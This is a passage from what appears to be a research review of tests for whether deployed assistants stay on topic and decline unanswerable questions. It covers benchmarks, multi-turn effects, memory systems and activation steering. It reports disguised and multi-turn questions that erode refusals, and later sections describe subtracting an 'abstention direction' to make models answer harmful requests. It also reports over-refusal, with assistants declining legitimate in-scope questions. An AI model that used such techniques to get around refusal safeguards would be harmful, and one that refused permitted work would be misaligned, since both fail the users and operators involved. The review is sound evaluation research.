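They also tried *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They recorded this activity on 15 in-scope questions, first with the normal system prompt and then with a reversed one that told the model to reject in-scope questions and accept others. They then added the difference to the model's activity on new questions. In small tests of three models in two jobs, combined scores rose by 3 to 17 points. These gains are for the best setting for each model and job, so an operator choosing a setting in advance might gain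 less.

Dong and colleagues developed a simpler method of this kind, which strengthens the system prompt. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method calculates the scores twice, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a general one such as "You are a helpful assistant", and combines them:

new score = score with the job + α × (score with the job − score with the general prompt)

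The number α sets the strength of the method, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the first word of a reply could be "Sorry" or "The". "Sorry" scores 2 under the job prompt and 1 under the general one, while "The" scores 3 and 4. Without the method, "The" has the higher score, 3 to 2, so the assistant starts to answer. With α = 1, "Sorry" gets 2 + (2 − 1) = 3 and "The" gets 3 + (3 − 4) = 2, so the assistant declines.

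In their version of OffTopicEval, the method raised refusal rates but had a price:

| Model | α | In-scope questions accepted | Plain questions declined | Disguised questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 (14B) | 0 | 88.8% | 33.1% | 44.7% |
| | 1 | 83.8% | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| | 2 | 75.0% | 59.2% | 67.3% |

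Acceptance of in-scope questions fell at every step for all five models in Dong and colleagues' table, although their text says it stays stable or even increases. This loss may be worthwhile for Qwen-2.5 (14B), whose combined score rose from 54 to 69. For Qwen-2.5 (7B), the score fell from 52 to 38, because at α = 2 the model accepted only a quarter of the in-scope questions.

### Models from 2026

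Dong and colleagues published their results in January 2026, but they used small and medium-sized open models. The closest evidence on newer commercial models comes from tests of whether assistants follow a company's rules. These tests use questions customers might ask, not exam questions.

In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues tested seven models with 5,920 requests across eight industries. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, similar to the high acceptance rates of most large models in OffTopicEval.

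In *Beyond Single-Policy* (June 2026), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They invented 30 companies with 882 rules in total and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For example, a company's assistant is allowed to describe products but not to give personal medical advice, and a customer asks which product suits their illness. The assistant should describe the products and leave out the advice.

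For five of the models, the researchers also split each request into parts that involved only one rule. The models made mistakes on 2.4% to 4.2% of these parts, but on 15.9% to 49.3% of the full requests. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate. Request length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the error rate was almost the same for the shortest quarter of requests (29.3%) as for the longest (30.7%).

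OffTopicEval can't reveal this weakness, because each of its exam questions is entirely outside the assistant's job and the right response is always to decline. Real requests are often mixed. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one rule. They also tried 30 mixed requests on each of three city governments' public chatbots, which mishandled 44 of the 90.

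## Unrelated questions in the middle of a conversation

Most of the tests described so far use a new conversation for each question, so that one answer can't influence the next. But customers often ask several questions in the same chat. Someone might ask the dishwasher assistant about the filter, the salt and the rinse aid, and then about *Breaking Bad*.

Each time the customer writes, the system usually sends the language model the operator's instructions, the whole conversation so far and the new message. By the fourth question, the input contains three examples of the assistant answering and perhaps none of it declining. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so these examples could make the model more likely to answer the fourth question even if it is unrelated. But three questions about dishwashers could also make a question about television easier to recognize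 as unrelated. An evaluator has to test the assistant to find out which effect is stronger.

The subject can also change gradually. A customer might ask which programme is safe for wine glasses, then how to get red wine stains off them, and then which red wine goes with lamb. Each question follows from the one before, but the last has nothing to do with the manual. A gate that compares each message with the previous one might let it through. A gate that looks only at the latest message can't reliably classify "And the other one?", which could refer to a wash programme or a television series.

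### After one off-topic answer

Lei and colleagues tested what happens once an assistant has already gone off topic. They used OffTopicEval's personnel assistant and began each conversation with a disguised exam question that the model had previously answered. They then asked another exam question, either plain or disguised. The table compares the refusal rates with those for the same kinds of question asked on their own:

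| Model | Plain: alone | Plain: after an off-topic answer | Disguised: alone | Disguised: after an off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 53.0% | 68.9% | 2.8% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 87.6% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 99.9% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 97.7% | 99.1% | 74.2% | 23.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 29.2% |

Llama-3.3 almost never answered a plain exam question asked on its own, but it answered nearly half of them after one off-topic answer. Gemma-3 and Mistral barely changed on plain questions, but their refusal rates on disguised ones fell by 51 and 64 percentage points. Perhaps these two models treated a second disguised question as a continuation of the first, but still treated a plain one as off-topic.

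The experiment doesn't show that the off-topic answer itself caused the drop. The disguised questions are long, and any earlier exchange might have had some effect. Lei and colleagues could have checked this by starting some conversations with an in-scope question and others with the same disguised question followed by a refusal.

The personnel assistant is also unusual because, in most other jobs, Llama-3.3 answered nearly all disguised questions even when they were asked on their own. Its refusal rate on them in those jobs therefore could not fall much further.

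Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a low failure rate on single questions will hold for a whole conversation. If an assistant fails once, its next answers may be much less reliable. Deleting an off-topic exchange from the history before the model receives the next message might help, though Lei and colleagues didn't try this.

### After several relevant answers

Lei and colleagues also asked the bank assistant varying numbers of in-scope questions before an exam question. Qwen-3 declined about 99% of the exam questions however many in-scope questions came first. Gemma-3 and Mistral had "flip rates" of 3% to 6%, which apparently means their decisions changed on that share of questions. Llama-3.3 and Phi-4 started with lower refusal rates, which fell further as the conversation got longer. Lei and colleagues don't report by how much, so it's unclear whether an ordinary earlier exchange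 could explain part of Llama-3.3's drop in the two-turn experiment.

The paper's text says these results are for disguised questions, but the graph's caption says they are for plain ones. The caption is probably right, because Qwen-3 (30B) declined only 24% of disguised questions in the main test. The other half of the experiment is too unclear to use. The text says attacks succeeded more often as in-scope turns were added, but the caption says the same graph shows refusal rates. If the caption is right, the models declined more often as turns were added.

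### Distractors in the middle of a task

A year earlier, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had built a larger collection of conversations for this purpose. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, wanted to train assistants to stay on topic as well as test them. They had language models write nearly all of the data:

1. **Choose the jobs.** GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote 60 scenarios for each of nine domains, such as health, banking, travel and taxes. One scenario was scheduling an eye test.

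2. **Write the instructions.** For each scenario, the model wrote a detailed system prompt that covered what the assistant should discuss, in what order and in what tone.

3. **Write the conversations.** A model wrote two conversations per scenario that followed these instructions, or 1,080 in all. They averaged about ten messages from each side.

4. **Add distractors.** The model picked five of the assistant's turns in each conversation and wrote an off-topic user message to follow each one. For example, after the assistant confirms a flight booking, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence.

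5. **Add the refusals.** The researchers gave every distractor the same reply, an apology saying that the assistant could only answer questions related to the scenario.

The researchers made one version of the conversations and distractors with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model. Mixtral often wrote on-topic messages instead of distractors, so they filtered its output with a model they had trained on GPT-4 Turbo's distractors.

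Many of the distractors are closer to near-miss questions than to unrelated ones, because the instructions required messages from the same domain but outside the scenario. For instance, the user in a conversation about currency exchange asks about the bank's community outreach programmes.

The researchers kept all the banking conversations for testing and used the travel ones to check progress during training, so a model couldn't do well on the test by learning which banking questions to decline. They also had two experts on dialogue systems write five distractors for each of 20 banking conversations, creating a harder test of about 100 distractors.

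| Model | GPT-4 Turbo's distractors declined | Human-written distractors declined | On-topic messages accepted (human-written test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% | 99.5% |
| Mixtral | 47.3% | 5.0% | 100% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 99.1% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's version | 99.2% | 74.7% | 99.5% |
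| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's version | 99.8% | 94.9% | 96.7% |

Fine-tuning almost solved the machine-written test, even though the models had seen no banking conversations in training. The human-written distractors were harder for every model. (The paper also gives GPT-3.5 Turbo an F1 score of 0.944 on the machine-written test, which would put it ahead of one of the fine-tuned models. Its precision and recall give 0.844.)

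The model trained on Mixtral's version refused the highest share of human-written distractors, but it also wrongly declined 3.3% of on-topic messages, compared with 0.5% for the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's version. This difference matters more in a conversation than in a test of single questions. If a customer sends ten on-topic messages and the errors are independent, the first model has about a 29% chance (1 − 0.967¹⁰) of wrongly declining at least one, compared with about 5% for the second.

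Training a model to decline could also make it less helpful in general. Sreedhar and colleagues checked this by adding their data to the training of a smaller model. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, the model's score stayed about the same on opening questions (7.75 and 7.78) and rose from 6.76 to 7.05 on follow-up questions.

### Why the human-written distractors were harder

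Sreedhar and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how abruptly the subject changes. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is an abrupt change, while a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like part of the same conversation. They found that human-written distractors tended to have higher cosine similarity to the assistant's previous message.

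The human-written and machine-written distractors also break different rules. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the distractors by the part of the system prompt they violated. About 67% of the machine-written ones fell outside the allowed subjects, compared with 33% of the human-written ones. Another 23% of the human-written distractors violated instructions about tone or style, compared with 4% of the machine-written ones. GPT-4 Turbo's 52.5% therefore only partly measures how well it stays on topic.

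Some of the labels are debatable too. In one human-written distractor, a customer who is closing a bank account asks how many pending transactions they have. A bank may well need to settle those before closing the account, so an assistant that helps with the question is arguably doing its job.

The scoring could also miss some refusals. A program searched for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", so a reply that politely steered the customer back to the booking without using them would count as a failure. Such cases should have been rare, because the models had instructions to refuse with a fixed sentence.

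### Whether later questions are harder

In a smaller experiment, Sreedhar and colleagues inserted distractors at different points in 20 conversations. The table shows how often each model answered them:

| Model | First turn | Third | Fifth | Seventh | Ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14% | 15% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 37% | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 22% | 53% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
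| NVIDIA 43B, after this training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

This is the clearest evidence that relevant turns alone can weaken a model's refusals. NVIDIA's original model answered about a fifth of the distractors at the start of a conversation and most of them by the fifth turn. GPT-4 Turbo's increase is small and could be due to chance, since there were only 20 conversations. A single-question test would have made the original NVIDIA model and Mixtral look about equally good, although one was far worse in a long conversation.

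*Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a change of subject. The researchers joined the openings of unrelated conversations, much as others shuffle questions between passages. At each user message, a model had to say whether the subject had changed and list the earlier turns that were still relevant. After a real change, the list should be empty.

The ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, varied widely. On conversations made up of factual questions, OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 0.97 for detecting changes of subject and almost never listed an old turn as relevant after a change. Llama-3.1 (8B) scored 0.62 and listed old turns after 88% of the changes, sometimes even when it had correctly reported that the subject had changed. Adding a phrase that signalled the change raised its F1 score to 0.70 but hardly affected how often it listed old turns.

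Sinha and colleagues also found that most models' F1 scores fell when the change came later. If the conversations with later changes were also longer, the way F1 is calculated could explain some of this fall. For example, a model that detects 95% of changes and raises a false alarm on 5% of other messages would have an F1 score of about 0.90 with one change among four messages. The same model would score about 0.75 with one change among 13 messages, because there are more chances for false alarms.

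An assistant can detect a change of topic and still answer the question. A general assistant should do this when the customer moves on to television. An assistant with a fixed job also has to apply the operator's rule once it detects the change, so a good result in this experiment doesn't guarantee a high refusal rate.

### Adding conversations to a test

Evaluators can't rely on existing conversations to contain suitable changes of subject. *MT-OSC* (2026) reports that most public collections of multi-turn conversations contain no distractions. Its researchers added their own, including repeated messages, fillers such as "Um." and related remarks that the task didn't need. The model should ignore these and finish the task, so their test is closer to the reverse one, in which a system has to answer despite irrelevant text.

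The dishwasher company could reuse its 40 familiar unrelated questions in four settings:

- at the start of a conversation
- after six in-scope questions and answers
- after one unrelated question that the assistant answered
- after one unrelated question that the assistant declined

The evaluator should write the earlier exchanges in advance and use the same ones every time, so that only the setting differs. Comparing the two settings that start with an unrelated question would show whether the earlier answer has an effect or only the earlier question does. Each conversation should end with an in-scope question, because an assistant that has just declined something might also decline the next legitimate request.

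Gradual changes of topic, such as the move from wine glasses to wine, need separate conversations. *Def-DTS* (2025) describes a method for dividing conversations by topic. Its labels distinguish between developing the current topic, introducing a different but related one, and changing the topic completely, and they could help an evaluator plan these conversations. A test could reach the same final question by a complete change in one conversation and by several related steps in another.

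### Stored notes about someone else

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, so something a user said weeks ago can affect an answer today. The memory system typically condenses each conversation into short notes and fetches the ones that look relevant when the user writes again. The notes act as a target text that grows over time.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a system would apply notes about one person to another. GPT-5 mini wrote 100 short essays, each about a fictional person with several unusual habits or needs. In one, Yuki Tanaka avoids shellfish because of an allergy. Of the 300 questions, three per essay, about 48% asked about the person in the essay ("What food should I avoid serving to Yuki Tanaka?"). The rest asked about somebody else ("Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?"), and the assistant was supposed to say that it had no information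 about that person.

A model judge accepted either a request for clarification or an admission that the information was missing. It also allowed the assistant to mention other people in its notes, as long as it didn't attribute Yuki's details to Noah.

These questions are much closer to the target text than trivia is. The notes contain the right kind of answer, and only the name is wrong. An embedding search could easily fetch the note about Yuki because the question and the note are both about eating shellfish. The model then has to compare the names, which Apertus failed to do when it described the wrong Nigerian project in the World Bank audit.

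The questions about the right person are an essential control, because a model whose memory system had stored nothing would have no habits to transfer and could easily decline every question about the wrong person. In this part of the test, three of the four memory systems tended to condense the essays too much, and the fourth, Mem0, often failed to store all the details.

Garg and colleagues show the success rates only in graphs. Across all their tasks, they attribute most failures to how the systems condensed, stored or fetched notes. They report that the answering model seldom misused notes it had correctly received.

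The results are hard to interpret because the 100 essays share only 30 names. If the names were drawn at random, each would appear in about three essays, and only about one would not appear at all. The judge's instructions indicate that all the essays went into one store and allow for several people with the same name. Noah Brooks therefore probably has essays of his own, which would make the answer "I don't have information about Noah Brooks" false. Giving every person a different name and keeping a separate list of names for people without essays would fix this.

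In an assistant like this, a truly unrelated question instead tests whether an irrelevant note changes the answer. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a user asks what colour blood would be if it were exposed to air, and the memory system fetches a note about the birthplace of fortune cookies. The model ignores the note and correctly answers "bright red". Its instructions let it answer without using the notes, so it has no reason to decline.

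## What passing or failing says about robustness

If an assistant declines almost every unrelated question, that alone doesn't show that it read its documents and found no answer, or that it would also resist a dangerous request. Nor does answering such questions show, by itself, that an assistant is unsafe.

### Whether declining means that the system checked its text

If the dishwasher assistant tells a customer that the manual contains nothing about *Breaking Bad*, it may have searched the manual, as the reply suggests, or it may only have recognised a change of subject. Some systems clearly do more than that. In the World Bank audit, GPT-5 declined 72% of the near-miss questions, even though their subjects matched the documents.

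But a model could write the same reply without using the passages, because television obviously has nothing to do with dishwashers. The wording of the reply doesn't show whether the model used them, since Apertus also reported that a fact was missing when Dandapani and colleagues knew the documents contained it. A model can also learn to reject unrelated questions without learning to notice missing facts. Fu and colleagues trained a model on shuffled questions, and it declined only 3.4% of near misses.

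An evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by changing the text and keeping the question. For example, an assistant answering from a manual should decline to say who composed the invented opera *The Glassmakers of Velluno*. The evaluator then adds a sentence naming a composer to the manual and asks again. An assistant that checks the manual can now answer, and it can't have learned the name in training.

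| Question | What the manual contains | A system that checks the manual | A system that only recognises the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who composed the opera? | Nothing about it | Declines | Declines |
| Who composed the opera? | A sentence naming the composer | Answers | Declines |
| How much water does the quick programme use? | A figure for the eco programme only | Declines | Answers |
| How much water does the quick programme use? | Figures for both programmes | Answers | Answers |

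A test with only unrelated questions covers just the first row, where both systems do the same thing. The opera question works as a control only if the operator allows the assistant to answer anything the manual covers. If the assistant may discuss only dishwashers, it should decline even after the change. The evaluator should also save the retrieved passages, because if the search misses the new sentence, a model that uses its passages correctly will appear to ignore them.

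Pairs of similar questions are another useful control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs that differ in a single phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the made-up novel *Starlight Reverie*. A system passes a pair if it answers the question that has an answer and declines the other. If it ignored the phrase and declined each question independently with the same probability *p*, it would pass a pair with probability *p* × (1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%. Passing a much higher share of pairs shows that the phrase affects its decision.

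The system might still be reacting to a familiar title rather than to the text. An evaluator can rule this out by asking about the water use of both the eco and quick programmes with two versions of the manual, each giving the figure for only one programme. The right response to each question then depends on the version, so a system can't do well from the wording of the questions alone.

When exact pairs aren't practical, an evaluator can match whole groups of questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with the answerable half chosen to be similar in topic and length. One pair is "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "How many cubs do tigers have?" A system can't tell the two groups apart by a change of subject alone.

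### How far a pass carries over to other unanswerable questions

A system can check its text carefully and still answer a question that has no answer for some other reason. Kirichenko and colleagues cover six such reasons in *AbstentionBench*:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
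- The accompanying text lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's meaning is unclear.

In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

Good results on one kind of question didn't guarantee good results on another. Models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in a set about things nobody knows, but almost none in a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

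Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse even on unanswerable mathematics and science questions, although developers train them on those subjects. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

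Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its ability to recognise unanswerable ones got worse on one set of mathematics problems and didn't improve on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The researchers suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers, which does little to encourage a model to abstain when a question has no answer. Their results for Tülu 3, a series of open models released at several stages of training, support this. The first two stages after the initial training mostly improved abstention, but the last, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced it.

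Two pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning always has this effect, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. OffTopicEval's results for reasoning models were also mixed. An operator who switches on reasoning should repeat the test, because a model that passed before may now fail.

Adding a search tool can have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues report that, on average across nine models, search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% but reduced correct abstention by 12.8%. More than half of that reduction came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search didn't make these models better at recognising unanswerable questions, but it did little harm to most of them.

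The researchers also varied the reasoning effort of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Its abstention rate fell from 46.6% at low effort to 45.4% at high effort, a difference of about seven questions that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether a correct, harmless answer is a failure

If the dishwasher assistant answers that *Breaking Bad* ran for five seasons, the answer is correct and does no obvious harm. The manufacturer may still object for three reasons.

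One reason to keep an assistant on topic is liability. Lei and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honour an offer its chatbot had made. An assistant that discusses any subject makes many more unchecked statements in the company's name. However, the case is a better argument for accuracy than for staying on topic, because telling customers about the airline's offers is part of the chatbot's job.

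The manufacturer also has no evidence for the answer, since it isn't in the manual. A test can understate this problem if the evaluator keeps only trivia questions that the model always answers correctly. Nearly all the model's off-topic answers in the test will then be correct, but customers will also ask questions that it may get wrong.

The last objection is that an assistant that answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one, has "fundamentally lost control", as Lei and colleagues argue. A manufacturer that sees its assistant ignore a rule about television has some reason to worry that it will also ignore a rule against promising refunds.

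For a customer with a simple off-topic question, a refusal means looking elsewhere for an answer the assistant could have given. Off-topic answers can still be reliable. Raters found the vaccine assistant's replies to 4chan messages about as correct as its other replies. Trying to prevent off-topic answers can also make an assistant refuse questions it should answer. A reminder to stick to its job made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decline 43% of in-scope questions.

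Some questions outside the manual also deserve more than a refusal. If a parent writes that their child has swallowed a dishwasher tablet and the manual doesn't cover this, the assistant should tell them to contact a poison centre or the emergency services at once, rather than reply that it can only answer questions about the dishwasher. A manufacturer that wants a strict assistant has to write exceptions like this into its rules.

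The operator and the customer can both have good arguments, so an evaluator needs a written specification to decide what counts as a failure. The same three replies to the television question get different results under three reasonable rules:

| Rule | "Five seasons." | "The manual doesn't cover this, but I believe it was five." | "I can only help with your dishwasher." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss only the dishwasher | Fail | Fail | Pass |
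| Say so when an answer doesn't come from the manual | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Answer any harmless question if you can | Pass | Pass | Fail |

An assistant that declined every unrelated question would get a perfect score under the first two rules and zero under the third. The United Nations computing centre's specification requires its assistant to refuse out-of-scope questions, so Apertus's trivia answers are failures even when they are correct. If an operator has no written rule, an evaluator can report how often the assistant answers unrelated questions but not how often it fails.

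A low refusal rate may also mean that the model never received the rule. The operator may have put it in a policy document that isn't given to the model, so an evaluator should read the system prompt before attributing the result to the model.

### Whether failure predicts trouble with harmful requests

Lei and colleagues go further and treat failure on harmless questions as "a proxy for the deactivation of safety guardrails". The idea is plausible because a model trained to be helpful has to hold back something it could write, whether the request is off-topic or dangerous. A model that changes its decision when someone rewords a chemistry question might also do so when someone rewords a dangerous request, so disguised questions strengthen the argument. The World Bank audit also fits this idea, since GPT-5 did better than Apertus on both trivia and harmful requests.

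A model's failure rate on unrelated questions can be very different from its failure rate on harmful requests. Apertus answered 65% of the trivia questions. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, it complied with 2.2% according to the official judge and 12.8% according to a second one. The official figure is too low because its total includes replies that the judge failed to label. Of those it did label, it marked about 4% as harmful.

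Two of the models in OffTopicEval show a similar gap. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, gave each of them 100 harmful requests from another public collection before changing anything inside the models:

| System | Unrelated questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus assistant | 65.0% | 2.2% or 12.8%, depending on the judge |
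| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 74.5% | 5% |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 60.6% | 4% |

All three systems answered most unrelated questions but declined the great majority of harmful requests. The figures for Llama and Gemma come from separate studies with different instructions, so the comparison is rough, but the different instructions are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

Models probably learn the two kinds of rule in different ways. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests whoever deploys it, but a rule against discussing television comes only from an operator's instructions. A deployed system may also have filters that catch harmful requests and let trivia through. Dandapani and colleagues cite a much higher compliance rate on HarmBench for Apertus alone than for the full system, though the audit doesn't show how much of the difference came from the system's refusal classifiers.

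These results don't prove that the systems in the table are safe. Each figure comes from a fixed list of requests, and a determined user can keep rewording a request until something works. The results show that a high failure rate on trivia can't replace a test with harmful requests. Passing the trivia test can't replace it either, because a dangerous request may be on topic.

The proxy claim could still be partly right, since models that do worse on off-topic questions might also tend to do worse on harmful requests. Three systems with similar results can't show whether this is true, but OffTopicEval already has results for 26 models. Researchers could give those models a set of harmful requests, with the same job descriptions, and see whether the rankings agree.

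### Whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism

Researchers have also looked inside models for a link between declining for lack of an answer and refusing on safety grounds. Two papers from November 2026 use activation steering, which Lei and colleagues also tried. The researchers average a model's activations (the lists of numbers that make up its internal activity) over questions that it should decline and over questions that it should answer, and subtract:

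direction = average activations on questions to decline − average activations on questions to answer

Adding this direction to the model's activations as it runs should make the model decline more often, and subtracting it should make the model decline less often. The model represents two kinds of refusal more similarly the closer the cosine similarity between their directions is to 1.

Lim and colleagues calculated three directions for declining harmless questions. They used passages that lacked the answer (from SQuAD 2.0), mathematics problems with no solution, and questions that assumed something false. In each of their main models, Llama-3.1 (8B), Qwen 3.5 (9B) and Gemma-3 (12B), the cosine similarities between the three directions were between 0.24 and 0.57.

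They then used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the one direction that best fitted all three. This *abstention direction* accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined squared length. The figure would have been 33% if the three had been at right angles to each other and 100% if they had been identical. The different reasons for declining therefore have much in common but remain partly separate.

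When researchers added the abstention direction, the models declined 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of the same size. The abstention direction also worked on trivia questions, which the researchers hadn't used to calculate it.

Lim and colleagues calculated a *safety-refusal direction* in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine similarity to the abstention direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, depending on the model. The two directions also led to different kinds of refusal. When the researchers asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the abstention direction produced a claim that there was no record of such a person. The safety-refusal direction produced the reply, "I can't provide information on that."

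The abstention and safety-refusal directions differ, but when the researchers subtracted the abstention direction, all three models answered most of the harmful requests they would normally have declined. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. When the researchers first removed the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with the safety-refusal direction, the effect weakened considerably in Qwen and Gemma but hardly at all in Llama, so the measured overlap can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary user of a hosted assistant can't subtract a direction, because that requires access to the model's internals.

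The abstention direction may represent a general tendency to hold back, not just a judgement that an answer is missing. Adding the direction also made the models decline 64% to 90% of friendly opening remarks, up from 8% to 14%. When someone wrote "Hey man, what's up?", Llama replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. If subtracting the direction reduces this tendency, it would make sense for refusals of harmful requests to fall too.

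Itai and colleagues found less overlap in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from 2025. They compared three reasons for declining: an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional, and a harmful request. They used 64 pairs of questions for each. These were the cosine similarities between the most effective directions:

| Reasons for declining | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Fictional subject and harmful request | 0.19 |
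| Ambiguous question and fictional subject | 0.16 |
| Ambiguous question and harmful request | 0.09 |

These values are small but probably not due to chance. The model's activations have 2,560 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions would rarely have a similarity above 0.04. But directions from the same model may be somewhat more similar than random ones, so 0.04 is only a rough threshold.

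Changing the direction for ambiguous questions affected how often the model declined questions about fictional subjects, but not how often it declined harmful requests. Changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of refusal. In one example, the researchers asked the model who played an invented film character. It said that it didn't recall the character, but after they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

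How the researchers built their questions may explain some of the difference between the papers. Lim and colleagues took harmful and harmless requests from separate collections, so their safety-refusal direction may partly reflect differences in subject or style. Itai and colleagues used pairs that differ only in the phrase that gives the model a reason to decline. When they tried separate collections, the resulting directions affected the model's behaviour less. But the papers also studied different models, so the comparison can't show how much the questions mattered.

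Both papers give operators a reason to be careful when they alter a model. An operator who changes a model's activations to stop it from declining legitimate questions might also weaken its refusals of harmful ones, and should test both behaviours afterwards. This risk is different from Lei and colleagues' claim. A model can have a working mechanism for declining and still answer a question about television because nothing has triggered the mechanism.

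Neither paper calculated a direction for unrelated questions. The closest examples are the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, which are related to the text but can't be answered from it. Researchers could calculate a direction for unrelated questions by giving a model the same questions with the right manual and with a manual for a different product, then compare it with the direction for harmful requests.
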